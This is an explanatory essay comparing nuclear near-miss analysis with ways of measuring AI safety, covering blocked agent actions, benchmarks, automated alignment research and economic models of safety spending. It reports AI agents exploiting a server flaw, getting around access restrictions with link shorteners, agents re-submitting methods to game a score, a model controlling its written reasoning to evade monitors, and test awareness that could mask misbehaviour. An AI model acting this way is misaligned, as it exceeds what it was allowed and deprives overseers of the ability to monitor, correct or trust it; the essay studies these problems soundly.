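The latest event on the list happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the lid had deteriorated. No emergency had begun, but analysts combined this damage with two other faults, an emergency sump that might have clogged and emergency pumps that might have failed. They put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000, which is 30 times the chance for the storm in the example.

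Davis-Besse accounts for seven of the 57 events. In September 1977, a pressure relief valve there opened nine times and then stuck open. A relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, and the operators did not realise the reactor was losing cooling water until the core was badly damaged. The programme later put the chance of core damage in the 1977 event at 1 in 1,000. Lessons from a near miss can prevent an accident only if somebody studies it in time and tells the other plants.

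In 2024 the NRC received 165 reports, analysed 24 events from them and found ten precursors, including one from an inspection. It counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, so they were on average about 67 times as dangerous as the others. Preventing half of the other 72 would have lowered the total risk by less than a fifth.

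The programme still gives managers something to act on. Emergency generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the record, which is a good reason to spend more on maintaining them. The NRC (1999) also had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, which it could miss without anyone getting hurt.

### How people judge a lucky escape

Without such calculations, people tend to draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions under pressure. All read about the same decisions, but one group learned that the mission had succeeded, another that it had failed, and a third that only luck had saved it. The participants rated the lucky manager much like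 the successful one and clearly above the one whose mission had failed.

The manager had taken the same risks in every version, so the outcome caused the differences in the ratings. A company that judges its managers this way will promote some careless ones. If skipping a safety check causes a visible failure in one project out of ten, about 73 of 100 managers who always skip it will have a clean record after three projects, and they will have finished sooner than managers who ran the check.

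A further experiment tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants operated a Mars rover and decided whether to drive it when a storm might damage it. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those participants were more willing to drive. They felt safer, although the calculated risk was the same for both groups.

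Feeling safer after a lucky escape is sometimes reasonable, since a good outcome is some evidence that the danger is small. But the participants already had the failure data, so a few lucky trips gave them much less reason to feel safer. Perhaps some of them didn't believe the data.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on what they notice about it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios such as a household or an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took fewer precautions the next time when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur, but more when the description made it obvious that a disaster had almost happened.

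Most of these choices were hypothetical, and real behaviour may differ. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. Dow and Cutter expected that the first false alarm might make people less willing to leave for the second storm, but found no evidence of it.

Georgetown University reports that Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that looked harmless. The researchers warn that recent success tends to make organisations complacent.

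An NRC analysis can make the danger of an event obvious even when the event looked harmless. A plant manager who hears that an inspection found some cracks may feel relieved that the staff caught them, but that is harder when the estimated chance of core damage was 6 in 1,000.

### A billion decisions at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to publish counts of events that might be near misses. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic made more than a billion decisions in research and engineering work in August 2026, and that the company's monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of them. That is roughly 21,000 blocked actions in a month. Anthropic sends about 50 priority cases a week to people.

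On 16 September OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. It started with six, according to Soni.

These disclosures give outsiders far more information than they had a year earlier, but the NRC could not yet tell from Anthropic's count whether August was a good month. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company's oversight measures cover how much agent activity it monitors, how long a review takes and how often it flags something. Estimating averted harm would also require knowing how many of the blocks were false alarms, how likely the other blocked actions were to cause harm, and how bad that harm would have been.

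The table shows two imaginary companies, each with a billion decisions and 21,300 blocks. In both, the monitoring stops 90 percent of the dangerous actions.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions attempted | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 900 | 18,000 |
| False alarms | 20,400 | 3,300 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a dangerous action causes harm if nobody blocks it | 1% | 10% |
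| Average cost of that harm | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm averted | $90,000 | $180 million |
| Expected harm from missed actions | $10,000 | $20 million |

Both companies would publish the same count, although company B is far more dangerous and its monitoring averts 2,000 times as much harm. An executive could not tell from the count alone whether to spend more on monitoring or to reduce the false alarms that annoy her engineers.

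Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. Blocks might become rarer because the agents behave better, because the monitoring misses more, or because somebody adjusted the monitoring to raise fewer false alarms. If a company's count looks worse than a competitor's, its managers also have a reason to prefer that adjustment. Most of the NRC programme's work is telling such cases apart, and plants must report their faults whether or not the numbers look good.

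Each event's severity matters even more if a few events account for most of the risk, as they do at nuclear plants. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, individual agents rarely misbehave, but a single decision could have greater consequences as companies automate more work. The count of blocked actions could therefore stay the same for a year while the expected harm rises severalfold.

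Anthropic could estimate the false-alarm rate with fairly little work. The 50 cases that people see each week are priority cases, so they presumably contain more real problems than the rest. If reviewers also checked 50 randomly chosen blocked actions each week, they would have 400 after eight weeks, enough to estimate the share of false alarms to within about 5 percentage points. Engineers could learn what a blocked action would have done by repeating it in a sealed copy of the system it was aimed at.

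### What incident reports say about severity

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes in more detail four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its model Claude when acting as an agent. The model ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified.

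Anthropic writes that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. The ranking is useful, but it combines what happened with what might have happened. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 also had minimal real-world impact. Tinsley and colleagues' experiments suggest that readers who learn only that little harm resulted will see the cases as disasters that did not occur and feel safer.

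Suppose an AI agent had submitted a form asking an agency to cancel someone's benefits. An analyst using the NRC's method would ask what else could have prevented the harm. If clerks fail to catch 5 percent of such requests, and 20 percent of the people affected don't notice and appeal in time, the chance of lasting harm is 1 in 100. A reader could compare that estimate with those for other incidents, and a manager could weigh it against the cost of a stricter rule about forms.

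But an AI agent, unlike a broken pump, can keep trying different ways to get past a barrier. If a barrier stops 99 percent of attempts and an agent makes 200 different attempts, at least one gets through 87 percent of the time, assuming that the attempts are independent. With 200 attempts at each of two such barriers, the agent would get past both about 75 percent of the time, compared with the 1 in 10,000 that the NRC's multiplication gives for a single attempt. Claude worked around a minor limit by using link shorteners, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got around much more serious ones.

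The NRC can also use decades of records on diesel generators, because a generator in 2024 works much like one in 1994. But failure rates for barriers against AI agents may go out of date with each new model.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The NRC's plant models are an example of probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps, estimates the chance of each and combines the estimates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to do the same for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They argue that current methods often test selected dangers, rely on undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most, and make no serious attempt to cover all the ways a system could cause harm.

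The framework from Wisakanto and colleagues starts with an AI system's properties, such as its abilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors look for the dangers each property could create and trace how those dangers could lead to harm in society. They then estimate each harm's likelihood and severity, record their reasons, and combine the estimates in a report card. The framework comes with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. The results are estimates of absolute risk, meaning the chance of a given amount of harm, whereas most AI tests give only a score.

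Anthropic's counts lack these quantities. But nobody has failure rates for most of the steps in an AI catastrophe, so the assessors have to rely heavily on judgement. Suppose a path to disaster has five steps and each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of about 12. If all five estimates are off by a factor of three in the same direction, perhaps because the assessors work for the company that built the system, the combined estimate will be wrong by a factor of 243.

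Nuclear engineers had a model first and then used near misses to correct it. One aim of the precursor programme is still to improve the plant models, for example by adding missing ways of cooling the core. AI companies have thousands of possible near misses but no published model for estimating how dangerous each one was. They also lack an equivalent of core damage, a single outcome that everyone agrees to prevent and that engineers can recognise. A company could start with a narrow outcome, such as an agent permanently deleting a customer's data, where it has both incidents to learn from and barriers it can test.

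Even a poor estimate of the total risk can help a manager choose between precautions. Suppose a path to disaster has five steps, and one precaution halves the chance of the third step while another cuts the chance of the fourth by a tenth. The first precaution reduces the risk from that path more, however wrong the estimates for the five steps are. But the manager can't decide how much to spend on both precautions this way, because that depends on the total risk.

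## Turning safety into benchmark scores

An AI company could measure safety with benchmarks, as it does capability, instead of estimating the chance of a disaster. Engineers could then see whether each change to a model raised or lowered its safety score.

Managers can also set a target score, reward the team that reaches it, and refuse to release a model that falls short, none of which they can do with a tester's doubts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that September, describes alignment tests that can stop the company's own staff from using a model. Failed alignment tests also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI used a safety score as a selling point in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. On hard or impossible tasks, the model went beyond its authorised target in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6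 Sol. A safety team can cite a result like that when it asks for more compute.

But the number has to measure safety, and many safety benchmarks have mostly measured how capable a model is.

### Safety benchmarks that tracked capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. For their main results, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put them on the same scale. Each model's capability score was a weighted sum of its 12 scores, with the weights chosen so that the sum varied as much as possible from model to model. This single number accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark scores.

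Ren and colleagues then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A rank correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the researchers counted anything below 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

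| Benchmark | What a model needs for a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Give answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
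| Sycophancy | Disagree with users when they are wrong | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a company could raise its scores on those by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Researchers used Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, as a measure of alignment. GPT-4o did unexpectedly well there after OpenAI trained it on users' preferences.

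The Brier score shows how capability can get into a safety measure. Researchers use it to test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In a simple form, it is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For a model that is always equally confident, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

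A model that is always 70 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time has a Brier score of 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, where the first part measures the gap between confidence and accuracy and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is always 99 percent confident but right only 90 percent of the time scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model wins because it is right more often. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 percent between accuracy and Brier scores, but only 20.1 percent between accuracy and a measure that leaves out the second part.

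A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be useful, since a chatbot that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for its users whatever the reason. The correlation matters more for budgets. If a fault shrinks as models grow, the capability team will reduce it anyway, and a safety team that takes the credit may be getting compute it could better use on other problems. Ren and colleagues recommend working on faults that will persist in larger models.

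Their correlations describe the models of 2024 and may have changed. Astra, for example, is more capable than Sol and also resists more attacks that use hidden malicious instructions, 99.8 percent compared with 96.2 percent. OpenAI credits special training for this, but comparing two different models can't show how much of the difference came from the training and how much from greater capability. Researchers can separate the two more easily by training one model against a particular fault and checking that its other abilities stay about the same.

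### Automated researchers with a score to raise

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave this job to AI agents in August 2026. The three researchers chose ten faults: sycophancy, deception, invented facts, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking, hiding uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, they picked a small, openly available model with plenty of room to improve.

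Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again. They were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy a stronger model's answers.

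Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies k numbers and takes the kth root. Suppose a model starts with a score of 0.5 on three benchmarks, and training raises two of the scores to 0.9 but leaves the third unchanged. The shares are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, so the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0. Raising all three scores to 0.7 would give a geometric mean of 0.4. The agents therefore had to raise the score on every benchmark to get any credit.

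On all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the faults in almost all trials where another AI improvised conversations to provoke those faults. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

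For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the humans.

The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each got a score with a typical random error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average, compared with about 5 points for the best of four human ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

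The fixes also lowered scores for following instructions on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, according to an appendix to the study. Anthropic's summary nevertheless says that the fixes improved the safety benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The methods passed the study's check for lost capability because, with only 200 test prompts, it could not detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Using 800 prompts would roughly halve that threshold. A revised version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserved capability.

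Among 1,601 attempts, Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of agents trying to cheat, mostly by submitting the same method again in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result, but the researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to raise its score could tamper with the scoring or hide its failures.

The study covers only faults that researchers already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training. New or rare faults have no benchmark. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked alone for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

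*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in research whose results people can't easily check, an automated researcher could produce convincing work that contains serious errors, and developers would wrongly believe they had succeeded. Supervising AI that is smarter than people, the task of OpenAI's former Superalignment team, is one such problem, but researchers can turn parts of it into a scored task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The researchers included Jan Leike, who had led the OpenAI team.

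### Astra's scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model behaves better on tests but has become harder to monitor. Monitors look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes as it works, which is less reliable if the model can control what it writes there. The figures for the model's control over its written reasoning come from the news site Forkast. Lower is better in every row of the table.

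| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Signs in those coding tasks that the model suspected a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Control over its written reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The office tasks were deliberately tricky, and misaligned outcomes included unauthorised purchases and leaks of private data. Users get the version with instructions by default, so the rate of misaligned outcomes fell by 63 percent for them rather than 82 percent.

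A model with a better score can still have more undetected misbehaviour. If monitoring detected and stopped 90 percent of Sol's misaligned actions but only 60 percent of Astra's, undetected misbehaviour would occur in 0.8 percent of Sol's office tasks (8.0 × 0.1) and 1.2 percent of Astra's (3.0 × 0.4).

Those detection rates are invented, and the real loss may be smaller. OpenAI mostly found evasion when it told Astra to evade its monitors, and it thinks many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without access to Astra's reasoning. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower" monitorability even when monitors also see the actions. According to Transformer, OpenAI also wrote that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

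### Why a good result can mislead

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives four reasons to distrust good results from AI safety research. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, wishes this research were more like car safety research, where engineers crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen in a real crash.

An AI system, unlike a car, might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while winning the Tour de France seven times, until investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career. A fall in misaligned outcomes could mean that training made a model better behaved or just better at recognising tests. If both would produce the same fall, someone who thought better behaviour was nine times as likely before the test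 should still think so afterwards.

A system might also behave well only while people can shut it down. In a similar case, Volkswagen programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators could test those cars on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real chance to seize power.

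Karnofsky's other two reasons concern future systems. Studying today's AI may be like testing a medicine only on mice, because weak systems may not show the behaviour that matters. And methods that work on AI with roughly human abilities could fail on far more capable AI, a situation he compares to first contact with extraterrestrials.

The comparison with mice is somewhat weaker now than when he wrote, because researchers can study deception and sabotage in the models that companies sell. Armstrong's case has become more relevant. The evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested, and Apollo had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour strong evidence either way.

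Arguably, an imperfect measure is still better than none. Even a crude sycophancy score, for example, would have given OpenAI's managers something to weigh against the users' ratings of the GPT-4o update. Chen and colleagues similarly chose faults that had benchmarks so that they could test fixes without relying on anyone's judgement.

Karnofsky's argument also gives more reason to doubt good results than bad ones. A model has little reason to fake misconduct, although it may behave carelessly if it thinks nothing is real. For example, Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 simulated security exercises, and it often considered that it might be in a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute could not tell how much this had affected Astra's behaviour. Still, a company can sensibly block a release over a bad score without treating a good score as proof of safety.

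The reply is weaker when managers reward the score itself, since strong rewards for a measured task can draw effort away from unmeasured ones. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips that train the model. A manager who compares improvements per dollar will find research on supervising smarter-than-human AI far more expensive, even if it matters more.

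### From a score to averted harm

Even an accurate score shows only that a model behaves better on a test. The harm this improvement prevents also depends on how often real users create similar situations.

Suppose Astra does 100 million office tasks a week, and one in 1,000 is as tricky as those in OpenAI's test. The fall in misaligned outcomes from 8.0 to 3.0 percent would then prevent 5,000 of them a week. If only one task in 100,000 is that tricky, the same fall would prevent 50. Some of these outcomes might be $20 purchases that the user can cancel, and others might be leaks of medical records.

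OpenAI's simulated coding tasks come closer to measuring averted harm because OpenAI based them on real work by its own staff. Among 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, so Astra had about seven fewer cases per 10,000 tasks. Engineers could review the flagged actions and estimate what each would have cost.

They could not do that for the worst category, actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, because the monitor flagged none for either model. Even if the monitor never missed such an action, finding none in 54,218 tasks excludes only rates above about one in 18,000, by the rule of three. If Astra did 100 million coding tasks a week, a rate at that limit would mean about 5,500 such actions a week.

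## Pricing a lower chance of catastrophe

Economists can put a value on a precaution before anyone knows whether the disaster would have happened. They multiply the fall in its probability by the loss it would cause:

value = (probability without the precaution − probability with it) × loss

Suppose that an AI company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $1 trillion, and that a safety programme would cut this chance by a fifth. The programme is worth

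0.2 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $2 billion a year

If the chance is only 0.1 percent, the same programme is worth $200 million. A budget of $1 billion a year is justified in the first case but not in the second.

No data yet show which of the two rates is correct. After fifteen company-years without a disaster, a manager who initially thought them equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 47 percent.

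She could still decide by assigning a probability to each case. At even odds, the programme is worth $1.1 billion a year on average, so she should approve the budget. She should reject it if she gives the higher rate a probability below about 44 percent. A colleague who started at 40 percent would reject it, and neither could show that the other was wrong. If she started at even odds, about 25 company-years without a disaster would change her mind, although such a record has a 78 percent chance of occurring even at the higher rate.

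The one-fifth reduction is just as uncertain. If the programme cuts the chance by a twentieth instead, it is worth only $500 million a year at the higher rate, and the budget is too large at either rate.

### The value of a statistical life

The $1 trillion in this example is invented. US government agencies put a price on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

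The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure of $10 million to human extinction. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that would be 5 or 6 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and the US lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their activity. Jones admits there is little reason to think this was the right amount to give up.

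In his model, people give up some consumption now to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of a period. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If that life is worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, V is about 180. Jones thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01. If so, and if δ is 1 percent, s / (1 − s) is at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

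For more exact results, he needs to assume how risk responds to money:

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the largest fraction of that risk that spending could remove. T is the number of years until the danger arrives, so Ts is total spending in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of the removable risk. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10 years. The table shows how the best level of spending changes when each assumption is changed on its own.

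| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
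| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 percent for the initial risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33 percent of the simulations, at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent, and between those amounts in only about 2 percent. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 400 times what Anthropic seems to spend on compute for safety research.

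### A check on the baseline

The model's baseline solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total. This is hard to reconcile with the model's own inputs. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, but it costs each person $85,000. Smaller sums return somewhat more per dollar because the first dollars remove the most risk, but even those return only about 40 cents each.

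The likely reason is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Its equation measures the value of a life in years of consumption but seems to count only one year of the spending, which lasts ten. Jones's rough calculation of 5 percent a year does spread the value over the whole period.

If the cost counts in all ten years, the best spending in the baseline is zero. It becomes positive only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent, or if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 80 percent of the removable risk. Spending the table's 15.8 percent would be best at an initial risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent would be best at a risk of 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though the questions were not specifically about the next ten years. Someone who accepts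 those estimates could therefore still justify very large spending.

In the abstract of his later chapter, Jones still claims that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. But he told Gilson (2026), who covered the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even for people who give no special weight to future generations.

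Nobody has measured φ or ξ, which is a harder problem than correcting the units. An economist can look up what people pay for safer cars, but not how much extinction risk a billion dollars of alignment research removes.

### What more safety compute might buy

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the work in more detail. An AI company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The danger grows with capability, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces it. If H is the hazard added up over the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe is

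P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan takes a starting probability of 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, which makes H about 1.39. He then moves compute from customers to safety research, so that customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

If compute shares stay constant, safety research can get 14.8 percent, almost three times as much as before. But researchers learn only 36 percent faster, because half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. The probability of catastrophe falls to 58 percent. It falls to 51 percent if safety gets more than a third of compute at the start and a declining share after that. Starting high helps because early knowledge reduces all the later danger, and because customers lose less at the start, when the company has less compute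 and weaker models to offer them.

If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same plan reduces it to 14 percent. H falls by almost half in both cases, but the same sacrifice by customers lowers the probability by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second. At a starting probability of 5 percent, it lowers the probability by only 2.4 points, so each point requires ten times as much sacrifice as in the first case.

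Gan says these numbers describe a scenario based on judgments about risk and are not estimated probabilities. The size of the reduction also depends on how productive he assumes safety research to be, which he set so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. Someone who thinks researchers would learn less from a year's pause should also expect less from the extra compute.

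Unlike Jones's model, Gan's helps answer whether customers or capability researchers should give up compute for safety research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it delays better models and the point at which the company no longer needs compute to develop them. If customers could use all the compute freed at that point, Gan favours taking the extra safety compute from them now in his baseline. If they couldn't, or if capability research already uses more than about 64 percent of compute, he favours slowing capability research.

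According to its accounts, Anthropic devoted at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to uses other than serving paying customers. Under Gan's rule, that share points to capability research. But it includes serving free users and some safety work, so the share spent on research could be below 64 percent. The result also depends on how quickly customers tire of extra AI services, a rate that Gan assumed rather than estimated.

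### Knowing the price and racing anyway

Even a correct price would not determine a company's budget, because most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. At the higher rate, the programme in the opening example is worth $2 billion a year to the world, but only $200 million a year to the company if it would bear a tenth of the loss.

Competition can make the gap much wider. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies know exactly how dangerous their research is. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before they accept it. If the three decide together, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A company deciding alone requires 0.0075, because it counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. If it also worries about losing commercial leadership, it requires 0.083, 33 times what the three would require together.

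In this scenario, the racing companies finish development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule on how much compute goes to research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, development would take 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4 percent. A company that follows the rule alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly slow down. Requiring every company to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the probability only to 54 percent.

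According to Gan, the contest for leadership explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44 percent if the initial probability is 25 percent. But he assumed that companies put half of their compute into capability research and chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so, without measuring how strongly they respond to it. If managers actually choose that share because they think the danger is small, the model would count the effect of their optimism as an effect of competition.

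*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, more of the industry's resources go to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

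Suppose that six companies are racing, that winning is worth $500 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost each company $1 trillion, counting its owners' other losses. With all six in the race, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, and each company wins with equal probability if there is no catastrophe. The expected result for each is

0.70 × $500 billion / 6 − 0.30 × $1 trillion ≈ −$242 billion

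If one company drops out and the chance falls to 28 percent, that company still expects to lose $280 billion. It is better off racing, although all six would be better off if none of them raced.

This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation, which would bind their rivals too, while investing billions in faster development. In the model, a credible promise by one company to be more careful can also lead its rivals to slow down. Giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few competitors it can reduce the risk, because the companies can also do more safety work.

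Rivals don't always have to race, though. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and see how far the other has advanced. In the model, safety research progresses at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading company gets ahead of that research. The companies care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end permanently.

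For example, suppose both companies' profits grow by 4 percent a year if they race and by 2 percent if they keep pace with safety research. If racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster, both are better off keeping pace once that risk exceeds 2 percent, though each might still be tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, either choice can be stable in a middle range, and only keeping pace is stable when the risk is high enough.

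Measurement therefore matters more in this model than in Gan's. Two companies that wrongly believe the risk is 1 percent will race even if the true risk is 3 percent and both would gain from slowing down. Ruling out a 3 percent risk would take 100 company-years without a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

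### A race in the laboratory

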